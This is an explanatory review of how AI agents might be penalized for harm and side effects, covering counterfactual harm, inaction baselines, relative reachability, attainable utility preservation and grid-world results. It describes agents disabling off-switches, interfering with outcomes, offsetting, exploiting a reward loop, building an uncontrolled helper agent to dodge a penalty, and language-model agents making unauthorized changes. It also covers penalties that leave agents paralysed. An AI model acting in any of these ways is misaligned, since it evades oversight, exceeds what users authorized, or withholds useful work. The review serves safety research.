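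The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. Its remedy also requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Trials of treatment 1 and treatment 2 would give the same results, with 50% of patients surviving untreated and 80% surviving with treatment. These results are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the treated patients who died would have lived untreated. An agent that knew only the trial results and assumed the worst would assign both treatments a harm of 0.2, and would treat nobody if λ exceeded 1.5.

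### Who owes what to whom

Critics of the counterfactual account raise an omission problem. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, so on this account Alice seems to have harmed him, though intuitively she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues solve this by making "no gift" the default action, which then counts as causing zero harm. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default action is to hand them over, and keeping them is harmful.

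This gives the right answer in both cases, but only because someone has already decided what Alice owes Bob. Richens and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a default action as a strength and compare it to choosing a control group in a medical trial. But the agent can't use the formula to find out whether it has a duty to help, so the designer has to decide that first.

The preemption problem concerns harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs even without Alice's theft, so the basic formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues offer a second version that counts only the direct effect of Alice's action. It holds Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, in which she steals nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs without Alice's theft and the harm is 1. One could also compare Bob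 with how he was before the theft. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends a comparison over time as part of her account of harm.

The direct version doesn't suit every case. Suppose Eve is about to torture a captive to death, and Alice can't stop her but can shoot the captive first, killing him painlessly. If survival is worth 2, a painless death 1 and death by torture 0, the shot has a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. An agent that maximizes the captive's utility minus λ times direct harm would leave him to be tortured if λ were above 1. An agent that used total harm instead would shoot, but it would also steal $1 from Bob to stop Eve from stealing $2, and Richens and colleagues think this theft harms Bob. They point out that the two cases have the same causal structure, so the designer has to choose between the two measures on other grounds.

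### A default utility instead of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a person's situation with a default utility, a level of well-being they could reasonably expect. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have caused a better outcome. When determining causation, the definition allows some other facts to be held as they actually were. A military drone that bombs a refugee camp therefore harms the refugees even if rebels were about to kill them all.

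Under this definition, doing nothing can be harmful. In one example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and Bob, the self-driving car's driver, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, but doing nothing would have injured him much more. If the default is that Bob arrives unhurt, doing nothing would have harmed him because steering into the fence was a better option. Steering into the fence harmed him only if there was an even better option, such as the swerve Bob says he could have managed if the car had alerted him.

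People can still disagree about the default. When an automated system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies, the family may compare this outcome with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital may compare it with what its best overall policy could have achieved. Beckers and colleagues consider it a merit of their definition that it makes such disagreements explicit.

Richens and colleagues object that the definition classifies too many cases as harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the definition allows us to assume that the first sniper still doesn't shoot when the officer attempts the rescue. Under that assumption the soldier survives, so the officer counts as having harmed him by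 not trying. Beckers and colleagues criticize Richens and colleagues for not using a full definition of actual causation.

The comparison between the two treatments depends heavily on how harm is defined. The table gives the chance that a patient suffers harm under four definitions. The last row uses a numerical version of the rival definition, as Richens and colleagues describe it, with survival as the default utility.

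| What counts as harm | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dying when one would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Dying when treatment 1 would have saved one | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Dying when any other option would have saved one | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

An agent that only minimized harm would have no reason to treat anyone under the second definition, and a strong reason to do so under the other three. Under the last one, however, even choosing the best treatment would not reduce the harm to zero, because the agent would still be penalized whenever the other treatment would have saved the patient.

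### The Paralysis Argument

All these examples involve a few people and effects that someone could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, consider what follows if unforeseen effects count too. They conclude that anyone who thinks it worse to cause harm than to allow it should do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to criticize the assumptions behind it:

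1. The moral reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing equal harm.
2. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than those in favour of providing an equal benefit.
3. The reasons for providing a benefit are no stronger than those for letting it happen, or at least not by nearly as much.
4. Almost everything a person does has many unforeseeable effects, good and bad, and these matter more than the foreseeable ones.
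5. Nobody has more reason to expect these harms after acting than after staying still, but they count as harm done in the first case and as harm allowed in the second.

The fourth assumption is less strange than it looks. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay changes which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different person is born. That person will affect other people's lives, including when those people have children. Eventually, some people will die in car crashes that would not have happened if the shopper had stayed at home, and others will survive because the trip prevented different crashes.

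Let H be the expected number of unforeseen deaths and B the expected number of lives saved, which are the same whether the shopper drives or stays at home. Suppose a death one causes counts k times as much as a death one allows. Staying at home scores B − H, and driving scores B − kH + b, where b is the value of the groceries. Driving is better only if

b > (k − 1)H.

If k is 2 and H is 100, the groceries have to be worth as much as saving 100 lives. The basic argument from the first section applies here, with k − 1 as the penalty weight and no penalty for the no-op.

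Counterfactual harm leads to the same result if an agent's causal model reaches far enough. Suppose an action is equally likely to leave a stranger 1 unit better off or 1 unit worse off than the default action would. Its expected harm is 0.5, because the formula counts the better outcome as 0 harm before averaging. For a million such strangers, the expected harm is 500,000, even though the expected change in each stranger's welfare is zero. The action then needs a known benefit of more than 500,000λ to beat the default action. Richens and colleagues avoid this in their examples by considering only the effects of a single decision on one person.

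### Ways out of paralysis

The philosopher James Lenman holds that people may normally ignore effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate the effects people may ignore from those they must consider. If someone may ignore a certain small risk of killing one person, it doesn't follow that they may ignore an equal risk of killing a million.

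MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people can do harm even when it comes about through other people's choices or through a long and obscure chain of events. They give the examples of an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator and a person who presses a button on a mysterious machine that ends up killing someone in the audience. Both seem to do harm. But the dealer knows what the dictator will do, and a person who is warned before pressing the button knows who will die. Someone driving to the supermarket knows nothing comparable, so the examples are weaker evidence that the drive counts as doing harm.

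The forum post *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* makes a related objection. If a driver unknowingly delays a bank robber, the robbery happens later and a little differently, but the driver hasn't harmed the victims. Changing which people are born might be similar. The comparison isn't exact, because the robber would have robbed the bank anyway, whereas a change in traffic can lead to the death of someone who would otherwise have lived.

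Others question whether staying still merely allows harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the first stays there until the second suffocates, the first has surely done harm. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, but think such cases are unusual. They add that if the argument doesn't require people to sit still, it probably requires something almost as bad, such as never planning anything.

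The counterfactual account of harm suggests another way to avoid the conclusion that the shopper should do nothing, since an action can harm only people who would have existed without it. As more of the population owes its existence to the shopper's trip, the trip can harm fewer people. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this change would take hundreds or thousands of years, long enough for the trip to harm a great many people.

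For an agent's designer, the most useful response is probably to assess each person's risk in advance. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to help any given stranger as to hurt them. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) argues that if behaviour raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The formula would then average over the possible outcomes for each stranger before taking the maximum with 0. The expected harm to each of the million strangers would be 0, and the agent could act.

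Under this solution, Treatment 2 would also have zero harm, because it lowers every patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, at least as far as anyone can tell beforehand. The agent would then lose the distinction between the treatments that counterfactual harm was meant to capture. MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar objection using an imagined ambulance with a computer that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if running the pedestrian over would save more patients on board. If everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, the ambulance may lower everyone's risk, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it.

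MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. Trying to prevent human extinction, for example, could have long-term benefits large enough to outweigh the unforeseen harms. This would permit some action, but only by people who devote almost everything they do to improving the distant future. The forum post objects that even they could not act, because anything that makes a long future more likely also raises the chance of enormous suffering. If harms count for much more than benefits, that extra risk is hard to justify.

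The same post argues that most people who believe in constraints on doing harm don't think it wrong to have children, although having a child also leads to countless unforeseen harms. They must therefore think that benefits can outweigh such harms. This fairly challenges the assumption that the asymmetry is strong enough to forbid everyday actions. But in the comparison between driving and staying at home, the unforeseen benefits appear on both sides and cancel out, so making them larger doesn't help. To answer the argument in full, one also has to reject the idea that people merely allow whatever follows when they stay still, or that they do whatever follows when they act.

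In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro applies the point about unforeseen effects to AI. A rule against causing any harm might forbid an AI from doing anything, because every action affects many later events, some of them harmful. He therefore defines a safe AI as one that does not "unduly" harm people, and leaves open where to draw that line. He also warns that an AI with strong principles against harm may still be unsafe. Giving harms much more weight than benefits can support the view that creating new people is wrong, and a powerful AI that accepted this view might try to stop people from having children.

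## Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

A designer who wants to penalize harm has to specify what makes people worse off, but nobody can list everything that does. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase, scratch the floor or step on the cat, and its designer will probably forget some of these. An impact penalty avoids the need for a list by lowering the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, whatever the change is.

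*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why impact penalties might work. People have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. Penalizing change therefore coarsely approximates everything a designer would want beyond the task itself.

The usual form of the agent's reward at step t is

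r(s_t, a_t) − λ · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and λ is the penalty weight. The baseline s′ is the state against which the agent's effects are measured, and the deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline.

The task reward lets the agent make the changes its job requires. A large reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward.

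### Three baselines and a vase on a conveyor belt

Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had chosen the no-op only in place of its latest action.

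The DeepMind paper *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares baselines in a small world where a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end unless the agent removes it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

To see how the baselines differ, suppose the vase would break at step 5, or at step 7 if the agent took it off and put it back. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, let the penalty be 1 for each step in which the vase is broken in one world and intact in the other. Under the stepwise baseline, let it be 1 for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. With λ = 1, the total scores are as follows.

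| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the vase | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and leaves it | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back | 36 | 48 | 48 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent rescues the vase and leaves it alone, as the designer wanted. But it would do this even without the reward of 50, because it would be penalized 16 for letting the vase break. The same incentive is a problem in another of the paper's test worlds, where the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent with an unrelated errand has a reason to take the dish away so that nobody eats it. This is interference, or stopping changes that other people or processes would have caused. Like the kitchen robot that shut out the cat, the agent is avoiding a penalty for something it did not cause.

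The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in both worlds. But it gives the agent a reason to break the vase after rescuing it. In the baseline world the vase is broken from step 5 on, so the agent is penalized 1 for each later step in which the vase is intact. Its best plan is to collect the reward of 50 and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own effects to lower the penalty is called offsetting.

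*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. Putting the vase back would add another point to the agent's penalty.

In its simplest form, the stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer prevent it from breaking, so the agent is never penalized for the damage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state and compares the results. The vase then breaks in one simulation but not in the other, and the agent receives the penalty as soon as it lets go. The stepwise scores in the table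 assume such a rollout.

### Measuring how much has changed

One way to measure a change is to ask how hard it would be to reverse. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps on the best route and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1, averaged over N if chance plays a part. Reachability is 0 if no route exists. The unreachability of the baseline is then

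1 − R(s_t; s′_t).

This measure does not account for the amount of irreversible damage. If there are 100 vases, breaking one raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so the agent then has no reason to spare the other 99.

Relative reachability, which the DeepMind paper introduced, instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

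where |S| is the number of states. A small case can be worked out by hand. Imagine a room where the agent can stand in three places and each of two vases is either intact or broken, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Let γ_r be 1, so that only the existence of a route matters. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all 12 states. If it breaks one vase, it loses the 6 states in which that vase is intact, and the penalty is 6/12 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 3 states, and the penalty is 9/12 = 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

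The relative reachability penalty therefore grows with the amount of damage, but by less with each further loss. In a room with ten vases, the first break adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only about 0.001, because every combination of intact and broken vases gets equal weight. The DeepMind paper suggests giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

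Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and write ∅ for the no-op. The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

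Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 after a no-op but 7 and 8 after some action. The absolute changes are 3 and 2, so the penalty before weighting is 5/16, or about 0.31. With λ = 0.67, the weighted penalty is 0.21.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If the agent is about to be shut down, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch preserves its abilities, which is a large gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero here, so it would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. But a penalty on gains can also discourage useful improvements.

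### Tests in small grid worlds

The DeepMind team trained simple learning agents with every combination of baseline and measure, using 20 random seeds for each. Scores ranged from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour.

In the sushi world, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with a starting-state baseline scored 0 because they took the dish. With either of the other baselines, they performed almost perfectly. In the vase world, the stepwise baseline worked with every measure, but the inaction baseline led to offsetting with most of them. One exception was relative reachability with γ_r set to 1. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version did not penalize the rescue, and the agent had nothing to offset.

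A third world contained a box that blocked the way to a goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. Unreachability scored 0 under every baseline because both routes made it impossible to return to the exact starting state. Relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer route.

For each penalty, the team tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The results therefore show that a good weight existed in these worlds, but they are weaker evidence that a designer without such a measure would find it.

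Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds, each with a different side effect the agent might cause: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. In the off-switch world, the best outcome was for the agent to accept shutdown without reaching the goal. All the agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, except the one without rollouts and the one without a penalty.

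| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| – with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| – with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| – penalizing losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
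| – without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent without rollouts failed the off-switch test because its penalty compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then doing whatever best served the auxiliary goal, including disabling the switch. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is then worth 250, and disabling it one step later is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would have made it 250.

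The table is good evidence about the baselines, since changing only the baseline made the agent fail in the predicted way. It is weaker evidence about which measure is better. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their settings.

They were more surprised that random goals worked at all. The default was 30 auxiliary goals, but five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with nearly every goal that involves it, so the damage will often make a random goal harder to achieve.

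### Larger worlds in SafeLife

These worlds were tiny, and the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. According to the paper, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds.

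*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but not for leaving green patterns alone. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The penalty used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the goal's reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal, and usually 3.9 million more learning the task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

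| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Another agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state. It avoided side effects well in the three tasks where little changed by itself. In the task where new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Comparing against the starting state seems to fail in a large, changing world much as it does on the conveyor belt.

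The penalty cut side effects in every task without any information about green cells, which is encouraging. But the agents in the main comparison were evaluated in the same eight worlds in which they had trained. In another experiment, on the easiest building task, side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds, but the penalized agents had lower side-effect scores than PPO even when every episode took place in a new world. It's also unclear why one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so nearly any goal can be used to detect the damage.

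*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also took up SafeLife, on the grounds that earlier work had mostly stayed in simple grid worlds.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both began as plausible formulas. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead began by asking why side effects matter. They answered that people may later want something else done in the same place. For example, breaking a vase matters because somebody might want to put flowers in it later.

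They therefore add a reward for being able to complete unknown future tasks. Each future task i consists of reaching some goal state, and the agent's ability to do it from state s is

V_i(s) = E[γ^N_i(s)],

where N_i(s) is the number of steps the best route takes. The extra reward is proportional to the average of V_i over all the possible tasks.

This reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Suppose the only two states are "the dish is on the belt" and "the customer has eaten it", and each is equally likely to be the goal of the next task. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the dish, which can't be undone. If it holds the dish back, it can still let the customer eat later. With γ = 0.9, the average ability is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 while the dish is there and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 once it is gone, so the agent earns more by stopping the customer from eating.

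Krakovna and colleagues say that an extra reward creates an interference incentive if, when there is no task reward, some policy earns more of that reward than the baseline policy does. The baseline policy is the default course of action, such as always choosing the no-op. To avoid this incentive, the extra reward should give an agent without a task no reason to depart from the baseline.

Their remedy is to imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. When a future task begins, the real agent gets the reward for it only once both agents have reached the goal. If s′ is the reference agent's state, the ability becomes

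V_i(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))].

The reference agent let the customer eat, so it can never reach the state with the dish on the belt. That task is therefore now worth 0 to the real agent too. If the real agent holds the dish back, its average is (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45. If it lets the customer eat, its average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so it no longer gains by interfering. The real agent still has a reason not to break vases, because the reference agent's vases are intact and tasks that involve them still count.

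Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, no policy can earn more of the filtered reward than the baseline policy. In these environments, the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and so provides a better justification for that older formula.

Randomness makes the comparison with the baseline harder. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna describes a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone if the person is coming and should not destroy it if the person isn't. Averaging over both possibilities gives the wrong comparison in each case. A designer can fix the random numbers in a simulation so that the agent and the reference agent meet the same events, but nobody can do this in the real world.

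The experiments used the sushi and box worlds, a world with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which the agent collected coins from among boxes. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered (in the sushi world) or caused a side effect (in the other environments). The exact method tracked the distances between states, while the approximate method estimated them with a small neural network.

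| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

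The baseline filter almost eliminated interference and had no drawbacks elsewhere. Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed in the coin puzzles because collecting a coin is irreversible. After the first coin, the agent could no longer return to the start, so the reward gave it no reason to avoid pushing boxes against the walls. The approximate method still left about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle, but it prevented two-thirds of side effects in a world too large for the exact method.

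### When the no-op is a crash

All these methods take doing nothing as the default, which works better for a cleaning robot than for a car. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

In an example from the DeepMind paper, an agent drives along a winding road with a cup of coffee in the car. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill the coffee, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize the agent for spilling it.

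Penalizing gains creates a further problem. Suppose the agent's auxiliary goals are worth 100 in total while the car stays on the road and 0 after a crash. If the baseline is doing nothing, which would let the car crash, then steering round a bend counts as a change of 100, and the agent is penalized at every bend. If the penalty counts only losses, steering incurs no penalty, but neither does any other action that leaves the agent better off than a crash would.

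Designers could replace the no-op with a default that is known to be safe, such as following the road, but someone would have to write that policy for each kind of task. Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and sometimes infeasible. They regard choosing a safe baseline for continuous control as an open problem that designers must solve before using impact penalties there. Counterfactual harm has the same difficulty because its formula also depends on a default action.

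Inaction rollouts are also misleading when an action makes sense only as part of a series. If the agent jumps, the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards, and so predicts a fall even if the agent intends to land on its feet. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would do next instead.

### The open front door

Krakovna and colleagues came to doubt the stepwise baseline because of a different example, in which an agent opens the front door because it has to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

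With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the vase, say 10, when it opens the door. From then on, the door is open by default and the vase is going to break, so leaving without closing the door adds no further penalty. Closing it does not cancel the 10, and may even add a new penalty because it changes what would have happened. The inaction baseline always compares the outcome with a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent has a penalty of 10 while the door is open, and closing it brings the penalty back to zero.

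Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case people want the agent to do it. Offsetting seemed like a fault in the conveyor belt example because the agent undid what it had been asked to achieve. The stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline allows both.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase example, the agent could earn 5 for every step that the vase is safely off the belt, instead of 50 for the rescue. Putting the vase back would then lose the agent 5 per step to avoid a penalty of 1. Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that the reward in the original test was poorly designed. In an early version, the agent kept putting the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly, and her team prevented this only by arranging the environment so that the agent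 couldn't catch up with the vase a second time.

This solution needs a reward that covers every result worth keeping. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that many tasks matter because of what people do afterwards. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do countless things they would not have done otherwise. Under an inaction baseline, all of this adds to the penalty, and no designer could write a reward for each consequence. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she had no good answer.

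Lindner and colleagues raise three more objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore later side effects. Some tasks are never completed, and the agent earns reward continuously while doing them. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model of the task instead. The agent would not be allowed to offset anything the goal state causes, such as the vase surviving, but it could undo anything else it had done along the way, such as opening the door. This gives the right result in both examples. However, the causal model must be reliable, and they do not know how to extend the approach to tasks without a goal state.

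Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to reverse something it did years ago that other people have since built on. They accept that the agent might still undo some useful work within the period, and that the comparison would miss harm that appears after the period ends.

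### From measuring change to listing permissions

There is now less hope that an impact penalty can spare designers from having to say which changes are bad, which was its original appeal. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, eventually shuts down the plant, and lowering it doesn't make the agent take toxicity into account. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

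Naiff and Goel explain that a power penalty based on the agent's own abilities can also fail if the agent builds a second agent that it doesn't control. The second agent can then become powerful while the first one's abilities hardly change. Krakovna now thinks it is probably impossible to define impact in a way that is both useful and independent of human values. She still sees a possible advantage in a separate impact term, because people could inspect it more easily than one large learned reward.

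Recent tests of language-model agents often specify which changes are acceptable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and a program checked every change the agent made against that list. The test did not compare the results with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

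The models made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer might also comment on a linked internal ticket. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents recover from errors, cites the relative reachability paper, so the older work still has some influence.

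A list of permissions avoids the highway and front-door problems because it needs no baseline, but an agent can still satisfy it by doing nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore also measures whether the agent met the goal, which the models did in 89.2% of runs. This safeguard doesn't cover the 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The right response is to ask what the user meant, but the models changed something instead 38.8% of the time. The checking program looks only for changes and ignores the model's reply, so on these tasks a model that silently did nothing would score as well as one that asked.

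## How strong an impact penalty can be before the agent stops acting

After choosing a baseline and a way to measure change, a designer still has to choose the penalty weight, λ. Designers hope that a wide range of values will prevent side effects without stopping the agent from acting, but in some environments this range is very narrow or doesn't exist.

### Small actions with large consequences

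Lindner and colleagues describe an inaction incentive in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. A robot that crosses a courtyard disturbs the air, and weeks later the weather may differ from what it would have been. In such environments, almost any action leads to a world far from the baseline. The agent either does nothing or, if the penalty weight λ is low enough to let it act, has little reason to avoid side effects.

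Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel carefully for a reward of 10, or take a shortcut that breaks a vase for a reward of 11. The penalty is λ for each feature of the world that differs from the baseline. Careful delivery changes one feature, the parcel's location, and the shortcut changes two. The scores are 10 − λ and 11 − 2λ, so the robot delivers carefully whenever λ is between 1 and 10.

Suppose the features also include whether it will rain at each of 1,000 places on a certain day next month, with a 30% chance at each. If any movement by the robot re-randomizes the weather, each place differs from the baseline with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which adds about 420 to the penalty. The scores become 10 − 421λ for careful delivery and 11 − 422λ for the shortcut. The robot prefers careful delivery to the shortcut only if λ is above 1, but it stops acting once λ reaches about 0.026.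 Below that it takes the shortcut, so no value of λ makes it deliver carefully.

The problem is most serious when ordinary actions such as moving have these effects. If firing an onboard weapon were the only action that had them, the penalty could rule that out without hindering normal work.

### Better prediction and coarser descriptions

A robot that can't forecast the weather expects the same 30% chance of rain whether or not it moves, so the weather adds nothing to a penalty based on the robot's own predictions. But if the robot can predict n of the changes in rainfall, the useful range of λ runs from 1 to 10/(1 + n). With four predictable changes, the range is 1 to 2, and with nine it disappears.

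Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's ability to predict, because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue, without experiments, that an agent can't calculate an impact penalty properly in a chaotic world it only partly observes, because errors accumulate in the simulations the penalty needs. Together, the two points suggest that the penalty is unreliable when the agent predicts poorly and can stop the agent from acting when it predicts very well.

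A coarser description of the world helps somewhat. If the robot's features include one figure for regional rainfall instead of 1,000 local ones, the weather adds at most 1 to the penalty and the useful range is at least 1 to 5. But chaotic effects can also change coarse features, such as the path of a storm, and an advanced agent may develop its own finer descriptions that the designer doesn't control.

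In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) suggest describing the world with billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. However, the largest changes aren't always the ones that matter. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. The choice of quantities therefore has to reflect what people care about.

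### Lowering the weight in steps

The obvious way to find a useful λ is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this especially safe, because the designer doesn't know how small the steps need to be. The agent might stay idle for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous.

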